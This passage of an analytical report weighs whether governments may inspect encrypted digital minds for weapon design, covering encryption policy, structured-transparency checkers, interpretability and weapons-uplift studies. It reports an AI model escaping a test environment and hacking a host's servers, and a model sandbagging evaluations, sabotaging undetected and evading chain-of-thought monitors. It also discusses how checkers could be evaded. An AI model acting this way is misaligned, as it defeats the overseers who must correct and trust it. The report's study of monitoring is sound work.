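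| Physical assets that governments can control | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for experiments with DNA. Encryption is the only one of the four without physical assets that a government can control. AI has no column, because Vermeer thinks the answers depend on how it develops. He thinks nuclear controls may be a useful model if dangerous AI needs large resources and special hardware. If people can eventually build it on ordinary computers, control of the hardware may fail, and he warns that aggressive restrictions could then do more harm than good, as they did with encryption. The best comparison for an encrypted mind would presumably also depend on the hardware it needs, since encryption makes it harder to read but it still has to run on a computer.

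Other writers disagree on this point. In *Locked Down*, a 2026 essay, Leicht argues that governments lost the crypto wars because nobody could control the technology, whereas AI relies on centralised infrastructure and vulnerable investments. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett compares guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) with the failed attempts to control cryptography, the source code of the Unix operating system, and pirated music. Both may be right, because Muffett is thinking about copying files and Leicht about the data centres and chips behind AI.

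In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that the US government restricted encryption for fear of criminals, and that encryption later made online banking and commerce possible. They argue that a government measure is more extraordinary, and needs more justification, the more it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A rule that every mind must be readable would clearly do the first two, and it would do all three if a president imposed it by decree.

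Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make attacks harder to carry out, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that a biological attacker who has the information still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. This challenges the assumption that a design is most of what an attacker needs, but not the claim that a mind can produce one. The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s doesn't settle whether this assumption holds for nuclear weapons, because it tested only whether young physicists without weapons experience could design a bomb from public sources.

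Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* (2026) draws on Clipper to defend AI models that anyone can download. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and compromised the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, the commercial models it first tried refused to process the attack data, so it finished the work with a Chinese model on its own machines. Coin Center reasonably concludes that restrictions hamper defenders. But the incident also helps security advocates, because the model broke into a company's servers itself, which no encrypted message has ever done.

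### Bostrom and Shulman on freedom of thought

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, give security advocates some philosophical support. They suggest, very tentatively, that freedom of thought, like freedom of speech and of reproduction, will "require adaptation to the special circumstances of AIs with superhuman capabilities in those areas". This is one of many propositions in the paper that seem plausible to them but that they aren't ready to endorse.

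They compare the adaptation to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. They seem to think that a freedom designed for people of roughly equal power may need limits when one holder has vastly more. However, campaign finance laws regulate what billionaires do with their money, not their thoughts. Taken strictly, the comparison supports rules about what a powerful mind may publish, buy or send, but not reading that mind. The proposition also covers only superhuman minds, so an emulated human who thinks about as well as anyone else would presumably keep the ordinary freedom.

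Bostrom and Shulman have another reason for monitoring private machines, which doesn't involve weapons. An AI might be able to create conscious beings inside its own mind and abuse them, which Bostrom and Shulman call "mind crime". They think rules to protect such victims may have to cover harm that happens "entirely within the private thought of AIs". People could also imprison, copy or kill digital minds on a privately owned computer without anyone outside noticing. Bostrom and Shulman therefore hold that society needs to govern whatever happens on any hardware that can house such minds, which includes monitoring private machines.

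A mind differs from a message in that it could contain a victim. Christiano's secure home, which protects a digital person from a cruel host, would also hide any prisoners that person kept. This argument assumes that a being simulated inside another mind can suffer, and it would justify searching only for victims. An overseer would need separate grounds to search for weapon designs.

Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced AI to speed up innovation, including discoveries that put means of global destruction within many people's reach. They say that AIs with criminal aims, or with aims their makers never intended, may need close surveillance during some phases of the transition to advanced AI, which is a narrower claim than a permanent right to read everyone. They also suggest that an AI might violate someone's privacy just by thinking, if it could accurately model their inner thoughts from public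 behaviour. An overseer with an AI like that could learn a good deal about some encrypted minds without a key.

### Human skulls are unreadable too

No government can read a weapon design in a human brain either, and physicists have long thought about weapons in private. Nielsen recounts that when Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein took the idea of an atomic bomb to President Roosevelt, they brought detailed claims about which materials would undergo fission and how a runaway reaction would lead to an explosion. Roosevelt heard these claims because they chose to tell him. A physicist who said nothing could have kept working on the idea in their head for years.

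Suppose a rule let a government read any otherwise unreadable mind that could design weapons. The rule would apply to many physicists, chemists and microbiologists. If someone invented a thought scanner, the government could make them all undergo a scan, whatever they were thinking about. Most people would reject this, including many who worry about weapons. So an encrypted mind's ability to design weapons is not enough by itself to justify reading it. This objection and the replies to it are reconstructions.

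The bare claim would also cover some ordinary software. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools for finding flaws in computer programs have outperformed unaided humans for years, and that anyone can download them. A flaw in the right program can be the main thing an attacker needs for a cyberattack. Yet the usual response has been to let defenders use the same tools, not to inspect every encrypted laptop that might be running one.

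Security advocates might reply, as an opponent could about Article 18, that governments leave thought alone only because they have no choice. The history of nuclear secrecy gives this some support. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as Vermeer describes it, gave a government commission ownership of fissionable material and of related technical information "of any kind". The US was evidently willing to control knowledge when it could. But efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons came to focus on materials, tests and missiles, since nobody could take back a leaked secret and determined scientists elsewhere could reach the same results. Governments lived with a great deal of private thought about bombs as long as they could monitor uranium, but this doesn't show that they would have left that thought private if they had been able to read it.

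Another reply is that encrypting a mind is a choice, whereas human thoughts are private by nature. This has some force for an artificial mind, whose makers could have left it readable, but much less for an emulated human, because encryption would only restore the privacy they had before.

Suppose a weapons physicist has her brain emulated and encrypted. One copy of her runs at the speed of an ordinary brain and knows exactly what she knew last week, so her ability to design a bomb hasn't changed. If the police had no right to read her thoughts last week, that ability can't give them the right now. The case looks different if she runs a thousand times faster, or as ten thousand copies working together, because she can then do things that no physicist with a biological brain ever could.

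The security case therefore has to rest on differences of degree, mainly in scale, speed, autonomy and concentration. The owner of a digital mind could make many copies of it, and each might think faster than a brain. A mind might complete a project without anyone directing it. One agent might combine the skills of a whole team, leaving no accomplice who could go to the police.

Differences of degree can justify a rule. Most people don't mind if a neighbour keeps a can of petrol in the garage, but they would expect the authorities to inspect a million-litre tank of the same fuel. The comparison with campaign finance also works better here, because those laws respond to the amount of money and not to rich people having opinions.

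But anyone who argues from degree has to set a threshold, and the argument doesn't justify reading minds below it. One encrypted person running at human speed would probably fall below it. An overseer might roughly estimate where other minds fall from the compute they use, which a host can measure without reading anything. The estimate would sometimes be wrong, since a better program does more thinking on the same hardware.

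### A design program that nobody is running

An encrypted file on a disk might hold a program that could design weapons if run. This borderline case is also a reconstruction. While the program isn't running, it has no thoughts to hide, and the file does no more than a letter. But a letter containing a bomb design gives its recipient only that design, while someone who can decrypt and run the file can get as many designs as time and compute allow.

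Key escrow would be poorly suited to this problem. Police who decrypt a letter learn what its writer had in mind, but if they decrypt a trained AI model, they get billions of numbers that probably don't include a list of weapons. To learn what the model can do, they would probably have to run it. They would then have a working program that could design weapons, and so would anyone who stole the escrowed key and a copy of the file.

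American export rules have treated model files themselves as sensitive. According to the forum post *The Open Weight Paradox*, the Biden administration published a rule in January 2025 that put the weights of certain closed AI models under export control, along with advanced chips. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. According to Leicht, the government imposed export controls on a single model, Anthropic's Fable 5, in 2026, and this took the model off the market. The national security publication Lawfare reports that the decision was later reversed. The controls resemble the 1990s export licences for encryption.

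Without the key, a file that holds a weapon designer looks much like one that holds a family's photographs. To find every weapon designer, an overseer would need general monitoring of disks and messages, which is far more than Clipper's designers asked for. But the program can't design anything until somebody runs it. If running it takes a large data centre rather than a laptop, an overseer could watch data centres and leave private messages alone.

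## The middle case: inspection limited to a few questions

Some researchers think there is an option between reading everything in a mind with its key and reading nothing without it, because an inspector can sometimes learn one fact about a private thing and leave the rest hidden.

Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, used the example of a bomb-sniffing dog to illustrate this in a 2018 talk. Without a dog, a police officer who suspects that a bag holds a bomb can either open it and see everything inside or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog never made a mistake, the officer would see inside only the bags that held bombs.

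Garfinkel later co-wrote a general account of the idea, *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020). The engineer Eric Drexler suggested the term "structured transparency". A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. In a secret ballot, for example, the public learns the totals but nobody learns how a neighbour voted.

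Most ordinary checks reveal far more than they need to. A barman who wants to know whether a customer is old enough to drink has to look at the whole driving licence, since a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. Cryptographers can avoid it with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. The customer could prove that a genuine licence shows they are old enough, without showing the barman their date of birth.

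### A check inside the controller

For a digital mind, the check would give a yes-or-no answer to a question such as whether the mind is designing a weapon. Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five requirements. The last column below is this report's reconstruction of how they would apply to minds.

| Requirement | Meaning | In a weapon check |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Someone can process information without seeing it | The host runs the check but never sees the mind's state |
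| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the answer to the information | A "no" doesn't show what the mind was thinking about instead |
| Input verification | The information comes from the right source | The check examined this mind and not a harmless decoy |
| Output verification | The agreed computation took place | The approved check ran, and ran correctly |
| Flow governance | The right parties control any change to the rules | No single office can change the question |

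Christiano's controller is an obvious place for such a check, because it already decrypts the mind's state S[t] at every step. A designer could add another circuit, Q, that takes the same state and returns 1 if the mind is designing a weapon and 0 if it isn't:

answer[t] = Q(S[t])

The host would receive only the answer and the mind's usual output. Q would probably have to examine many states in a row, since a single moment of thought seldom shows what a project is for.

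*Safe crime detection* (Trask, 2017) describes a small prototype of a private check for data. It combines homomorphic encryption with a neural network, so that a detector can make predictions about encrypted data without exposing either the data or the detector. Trask tested it on spam, where thousands of training examples are easy to collect, but nobody has a similar collection of minds that were designing new weapons.

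Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* (2024) sketches a larger system, in which AI systems search rich data inside a secure boundary for plots such as bombings or bioterrorism and can report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions about a particular case. Substantial evidence of a serious threat would allow wider access, much as a subpoena does. Drexler admits that a large system of this kind would be complex, would have more ways to fail as it grew, and would require people to trust its design and operation.

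The NSA once experimented with a similar approach in ThinThread, a monitoring system started by agency official William Binney and described by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. ThinThread filtered data and encrypted it automatically. It decrypted data about a person only if a judge found probable cause to connect them with serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread just before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked the filtering and encryption. So the technology may have been feasible, but the agency that ran it was free to drop the protections.

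### Ten thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate checker would mostly flag innocent minds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a billion digital minds and ten of them are designing weapons. The checker catches 99% of the designers and wrongly flags one innocent mind in 100,000.

- Designers flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Innocent minds flagged: 999,999,990 × 0.00001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. The checker seems much better than that because it is right about nearly every mind it examines, but there are a hundred million innocent minds for every designer. In general, if p is the share of minds designing weapons, s is the share of designers that the checker catches and f is the share of innocent minds that it wrongly flags, then the chance that a flagged mind is really a designer is

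sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

When p is tiny, the result depends mostly on how f compares with p:

| Innocent minds wrongly flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | About 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | About 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | About 50% |

These figures are for one round of checks. If the overseer ran the check every day and its mistakes were random, it would produce 3.65 million false flags a year. More likely, it would wrongly flag the same minds repeatedly. A mind that designs vaccines has to think about how viruses infect cells, and one that secures power stations has to think about how to attack them. The minds that a society worried about weapons most needs would therefore bear most of the suspicion.

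A second check could help a lot. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, an average of only 0.1 innocent minds out of the 10,000 would fail both checks, while nearly all the designers would. But the mistakes would probably be related, since vaccine work that misled one checker might well mislead another.

As Garfinkel fairly points out in favour of automatic checks, people can measure their accuracy and argue about what rate of false alarms is acceptable. Nobody has such figures for an individual police officer's hunches. For weapon design, though, accuracy would be difficult to measure. To be reasonably sure that a checker misses fewer than 1% of designers, testers would have to see it catch about 300 in a row. They would presumably have to create most of those test cases, and a checker that recognises staged weapon projects might miss a real one.

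### What happens to a flagged mind

An officer opens a bag when the dog barks. An overseer who likewise opened every mind the limited inspection flagged would open a thousand to find one designer. This would affect only one innocent mind in 100,000, far fewer than if officials read everybody, but it would still mean searching 10,000 innocent people more thoroughly than the police have ever searched anyone.

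The larger problem also arises in key escrow. Nobody knows in advance which minds the checker will flag, so there must be a way to open every mind, which amounts to a master key. Designers could restrict the key by having the controller release a mind's state only after a flag, and only if several independent offices agree. This would be safer than a database of keys, but a thief or a corrupt government could try to get a mind falsely flagged and produce the required approvals.

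Drexler's subpoena and ThinThread's judge are meant to limit who gets opened. A judge who took the rule seriously would not accept a flag alone, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of guilt is far below any usual standard for probable cause. Investigators would first need other evidence, such as what the mind had bought or whom it had contacted. The check would then mainly help them decide where to look.

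An overseer could also respond to a flag without reading anything. The host can pause the mind or block its messages without a key, and investigators could question the mind and its associates in the ordinary way. An innocent person who was wrongly flagged would then lose time instead of privacy, although a month's pause is a kind of imprisonment. This seems the most promising version of limited inspection. Its weakness is that investigators might never learn whether the flag was correct, but would still have to decide when to let the mind run again.

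In another version, the controller could refuse to continue a line of work that the checker identified as weapon design, without telling the overseer or anyone else outside. This would avoid creating a list of suspects. But an offender could rephrase the work until the checker let it through, and no one would notice the attempts.

### The objections to a checker

Cryptographers would say that answering even one question about a message's contents for an outsider already breaks the encryption. In ordinary end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) explains that outsiders must also be unable to learn anything about the contents, including the first letter or whether a given word appears. An answer to "Is this a weapon design?" would tell them something about the contents.

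Supporters of limited inspection can accept this and argue that the loss is small. An overseer learns almost nothing about a mind from a single "no", because nearly every mind gets the same answer. But the loss grows quickly with the number of questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, and thirty about a billion, so an overseer who could freely choose new questions could read a mind one answer at a time.

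Drexler proposes a limited "query budget" for this reason, and says that such limits can block mass surveillance. For weapon checks, the limit would have to apply to the number of different questions, since the overseer would ask a billion minds the same one. Checking every mind is general monitoring, however little the check reports, so in that respect the scheme is more intrusive than Clipper. Supporters can reply that airport dogs sniff everyone's luggage and few passengers object.

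In 2021 many of the experts who had fought key escrow objected to scanning messages on phones before encryption, and their main worries also apply to encrypted minds. The checker has to work on the mind's readable state, so anyone who could replace it with a copying program could take the whole state. The authority to update the checker would therefore be a new master key. The designers could make updates impossible, but then nobody could extend the checker to cover kinds of weapon invented later.

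The overseer could also change the question. A circuit that looks for weapon design isn't very different from one that looks for plans to organise a strike, and the host would see the same one-digit answer from either. Trask and colleagues would give control of the question to several parties, using cryptography to prevent any of them from acting alone. The parties might include a court, a civil liberties group and a foreign government. This works unless they all agree to a harmful question, which they might do in the weeks after an attack.

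Publishing the checker would let outsiders see what it looks for, but weapon designers could then practise against it in private until they passed. Garfinkel describes a partial answer from the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, who showed in 2016 that zero-knowledge proofs can often establish that an agency is still using the procedure the public approved, and that the procedure has certain formal properties, without revealing its details. But such a proof doesn't show that the procedure was a good one to begin with. Formal properties have to be defined exactly, as in treating two cases alike if they differ only in a specified respect, and nobody has an exact definition of weapon design.

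So people would still have to trust whoever wrote the checker. If it were a neural network, its developers could perhaps train it to flag a particular dissident's habits of thought, and outside auditors might not notice. Trask and colleagues call a version of this worry the recursive oversight problem. An overseer needs access to information to prevent its misuse, and can then misuse it. They propose letting auditors run targeted tests on the encrypted process without seeing the underlying data. Many small organisations could then watch the overseer, because none of them would need to be trusted with anyone's mind. These tests wouldn't settle what the checker should look for, and Trask and colleagues themselves say that one must always ask for whom an information flow is ideal.

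Garfinkel's dog also makes it hard for an officer to lie about a search, because the owner of the bag can see that the police used a dog and hear whether it barked. That advantage would be easy to lose with a mind, which might not know that a checker had flagged it. The controller could tell the mind about each flag, which would make abuse easier to expose but would also warn the weapon designers.

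### Decrypted minds are hard to read

All of this assumes that somebody can build a checker that recognises weapon design. The Clipper dispute gives no reason to expect that, because it concerned telephone calls, which are easy to understand once decrypted. A decrypted mind, like a trained AI model, is an enormous collection of numbers, which is much harder to interpret.

Both sides often overlook this difference. It weakens the security case for escrow, since a key might give investigators much less than a wiretap does. It helps the privacy side less than one might hope, because a thief can run a stolen mind without understanding it, and an interrogator can question the copy. The difference is crucial for limited inspection because the checker has to turn the numbers into a judgement about what the mind is doing, and 99% accuracy is realistic only if the science of reading minds can support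 it.

That science has made some progress with language models, the AI systems that produce text. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a technique they call the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer its activity is a long list of numbers. The lens works roughly as follows:

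1. The researchers run the model on a thousand sample texts and calculate how a small change in the activity at one layer would alter the model's final layer, at that point in the text and later.
2. They average these effects into a single table of numbers for the layer. The average removes what is peculiar to any one text.
3. To read a new piece of activity, they multiply it by the table and convert the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary.
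4. The highest-scoring words show what the activity disposes the model to say, whether or not it ever says it.

The words often reveal unspoken reasoning. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives an example in which Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" before Claude answered, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the reply. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. The changed answer is good evidence that the lens had found something the model was using to reason.

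Some of the results are directly relevant to weapon checks. When Claude read the raw letters of a protein sequence, the lens showed the protein's biological function. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary requests. When the researchers suppressed the readable patterns, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. If that held for harder work, a mind probably couldn't design a weapon entirely outside the part that the lens can read.

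It might be harder to tell from the words what the work is for. "Toxin" would appear in a mind making a poison and in one making the antidote. Gurnee and colleagues say the lens captures the model's readable patterns only approximately and incompletely. In its basic form, it can find only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless. Anthropic says the readable patterns hold a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

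A mind might also learn to hide its thoughts from the lens. When researchers told Claude not to think about something, the concept showed up less than when they told it to think about it, but much more than when they hadn't mentioned it. That suggests Claude has poor control over its thoughts, at least in response to a simple instruction. A mind trained to avoid certain patterns might have more control. An emulated human would be a separate problem, because the lens depends on a language model's fixed vocabulary, which a brain doesn't have.

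The other common way to monitor a language model is to read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

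OpenAI adds that most of these findings come from tests where it told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol overall. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. But a weapon checker would have to work on minds that were trying to hide. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond the chain of thought.

The trend could get worse. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less alarmed by the effect on Astra than by the precedent. They feared other companies would take the technique further and produce models whose reasoning humans couldn't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for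 readable reasoning.

A checker can use methods that humans can't follow, so it doesn't need a readable chain of thought in every case. But people would find it hard to justify opening a mind, or pausing it for a month, based only on an answer the checker couldn't explain.

### AI services that hide data from their host

The nearest thing to an encrypted mind in everyday use is an AI service that keeps its users' data from the company that runs it. Apple introduced one, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts the request for particular servers, and Apple says they delete the data after answering and that even its own administrators can't read it. The service also uses output verification, since Apple publishes the servers' software for inspection and the phone sends requests only to servers that can prove they are running a published version.

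In 2025 WhatsApp announced Private Processing, which is meant to let an AI system summarise messages without Meta or WhatsApp reading them. It relies on a sealed area of the processor that is supposed to keep out even the machine's owner. Google announced a comparable service, Private AI Compute, later that year. These services run at practical speeds because the processor works on readable data inside the sealed area, whereas homomorphic encryption computes on data that stays encrypted. But users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers with physical access to the machines have broken this kind of protection more than once.

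The provider of such a service can't search conversations for someone planning an attack, and it has no transcripts to give the police. It can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, limit how many requests a device sends, and put a filter inside the sealed area. It is harder to say whether the filter may report what it finds. Knodel and colleagues hold that an AI feature on a server is compatible with end-to-end encryption only if no third party can see or use the content without breaking the encryption, and the service uses each person's content solely to fulfil that person's requests. A filter seems to meet those conditions if it only makes the model refuse, but not if it alerts the company.

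In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues suggest a looser arrangement for services such as therapy apps. The company would check whether its model was breaking quality guidelines without learning anything specific about any user. Such a check could show that a model had begun to help with weapons, so the company could retrain it, but wouldn't identify who had asked.

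OpenAI's precautions with Astra show what a provider would give up by sealing its service. OpenAI monitors every outside use in which the model operates tools. When it uses the model internally, it monitors the full record of the model's work, including the chain of thought. In a sealed service, that monitoring would have to run inside the seal, and OpenAI would have to decide which results could come out.

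The comparison with an encrypted mind is limited because these services hide the user's data but not the model. The provider chose the model, can test it for months before release, and can replace it if it proves dangerous. A typical request also ends within seconds or minutes, and the server then discards it. An encrypted mind would keep its memories and could work on one project for years. Its host wouldn't know what program was running and couldn't assume that anyone had trained it to refuse anything.

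## How much of a weapon is its design

Suppose an encrypted mind finishes designing a weapon and nobody outside knows. Security advocates think most of the danger is already present, because the design was what the mind's owners lacked. Privacy advocates can answer with Kapoor and Narayanan's point that an attacker who has the information still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The police can look for these without decrypting the mind. Which side is right depends on the kind of weapon.

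Some simple arithmetic helps here. Let d be the chance that a group gets a working design without the mind's help. Let r be the chance that a group with a design completes the rest, which means obtaining the materials, building the weapon and using it before anyone intervenes. Then:

- Chance of an attack without the mind = d × r
- Chance of an attack once the mind has supplied a design = r

Once the mind has finished the design, the chance of an attack is therefore r, which is 1/d times the earlier chance. If d is 50% and r is 1%, for example, the mind raises the chance of an attack from 0.5% to 1%. A hidden design may add little danger because the group would probably fail at the later stages, or because it could have found a design in a library anyway. This model is a reconstruction, and it assumes that the mind supplies a design and then stops. A mind that went on advising the builders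 would raise r as well.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The best evidence about nuclear design comes from the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government. France became the fourth country with nuclear weapons when it tested a bomb in 1960, and American analysts began to worry about an unknown "Nth country" that might be next. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) explains that the laboratory wanted to see whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources.

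The experiment began in May 1964 with two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who agreed to work on it half-time. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They put in three person-years over about two and a half years, and the laboratory formally ended the experiment on April 10, 1967.

The laboratory required the physicists to put every technical question in writing, because its own weapon designers might have revealed by their expressions that the physicists were on the right track. Senior staff answered in place of the engineers and test crews that a real country would have had. Their answers were valuable, but the exchanges were slow, and the physicists never got to defend their ideas in front of experienced colleagues.

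They also chose the harder of two basic types of bomb, partly because it was a more appealing problem, and wrote afterwards that they could have finished the other much sooner. Two laboratory physicists who reviewed the work said that a real government might care more about quick results.

Government reviewers blacked out the conclusions of the summary report before releasing it, so we have to rely on other documents for the verdict. According to a State Department memo reproduced by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records, the physicists "succeeded in achieving a workable nuclear weapons design". Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as big as Hiroshima. But nobody built the bomb. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts have doubted the physicists' confidence, and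 that the reviewers' critique is so heavily redacted that its objections are unclear. The design probably impressed people who knew the subject, but it is less certain that it would have worked.

According to the cost estimates that survived the redactions, producing the plutonium would have required a facility costing about $60 million in 1960s prices, with several hundred staff and running costs of about $10 million a year. The design had taken three people working mostly part-time. For a basic bomb, then, d is fairly high for any government that can hire good physicists, while r depends on getting fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, says fissile material was also the bottleneck for amateurs. After Ted Taylor, a leading American weapon designer, hinted in a book that a very simple bomb was possible, at least two people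 came up with plausible designs of their own.

This favours the privacy side, because a hidden mind that designed a basic nuclear bomb would have done what people with a good library could already do in the 1960s. But Frank didn't think just any three physicists would have succeeded. He said these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A small terrorist group might not be able to recruit such people, so a hidden mind would be more useful to it.

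A mind might also design something more advanced. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden thought their own bomb was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without one. Even experts can be badly wrong about an untested design. The designers of the American thermonuclear bomb tested in 1954 as Castle Bravo expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. A better mind would presumably make better predictions, but it would still rely on other people's measurements.

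A stronger reply from security advocates is that a mind could work on r too. Fissile material is hard to get partly because the known ways of making it need large plants, and finding a cheaper way is also intellectual work. So some of what looks like a physical barrier may be a lack of knowledge. This reply is a reconstruction, and nobody knows whether a much cheaper way exists. Even if it does, the group would still need a building, equipment and uranium, all of which inspectors can look for.

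### Aum Shinrikyo and tacit knowledge

For chemical and biological weapons, the usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult of the 1980s and 1990s. Nielsen recalls that it sought weapons that would kill nearly everyone on Earth. Few terrorist groups have had resources like Aum's, which included around 10,000 members in Japan, assets that some estimates put at close to a billion dollars, and followers with scientific training.

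Aum's biological programme failed anyway. In the early 1990s members tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, with no known deaths. The anthrax they sprayed from a Tokyo building in 1993 was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The chemical programme got further, producing the nerve agent sarin, which the cult released in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed about twenty people, and thousands sought treatment. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), concluded that the cult had trouble spreading its agents effectively even when it managed to make them.

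Aum didn't have to invent anything, since governments had developed these weapons decades earlier. In the model's terms, d was close to 1, yet the cult did far less damage than it wanted. Some of its failures were mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught, so Aum's example doesn't show that a hidden mind would have been useless to it.

Scholars of weapons programmes explain many such failures by tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and can't fully write down. A bread recipe, for example, doesn't teach a baker how the dough should feel. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability to make them if designers stopped designing and testing. They held that even design takes judgement, which younger designers learn when senior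 colleagues review their proposals. Frank made a similar point when he introduced the briefings on the Livermore experiment. Many people after the war had believed that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper, but he said that understanding is much harder to pass on than a blueprint.

The experiment fits this argument awkwardly, because three beginners produced a credible design without a mentor. Perhaps tacit knowledge matters more for building a bomb, which the experiment didn't test, than for designing one.

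In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, examined the large Soviet and American biological weapons programmes and several smaller ones, including Aum's. She found that results depended heavily on how well people worked together and passed on their skills, and that money and written instructions couldn't make up for a badly run team. Secrecy made this worse, because a group that hides its work from outsiders often also keeps its own members from learning from one another.

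This research weakens the claim that a design is most of a weapon, but it also makes the difference between a message and a mind more important. Written instructions can't answer questions, whereas a mind could look at a photograph of a failed experiment, suggest what went wrong and propose another attempt, which is part of what an experienced colleague does. It could also give each member of a secretive team advice that they can't get from the others. If so, tacit knowledge would be a weaker barrier for a group that had such a mind than for one that had only instructions.

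### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

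The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus isn't known to cause disease. Nobody taught them techniques or told them which materials to use, so they had to pick from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
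| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters for the central tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the main measure could easily be chance. Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. Participants with AI also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

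So AI seems to have raised r slightly for these novices. A very large effect looks unlikely, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful one. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the central tasks.

The trial suggests why the help was modest. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not notice such errors. Participants who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Tacit knowledge may also be less of a barrier than some believe. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard without a mentor, but more than half of the participants with only the internet managed it.

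The trial is much less informative about an expert designer, because the participants carried out a known kind of procedure and didn't invent anything. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more from AI than novices, since they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. That could explain why AI has sped up trained researchers' work in other studies. An encrypted mind might itself be the expert, and its owners could recruit people who already have laboratory skills.

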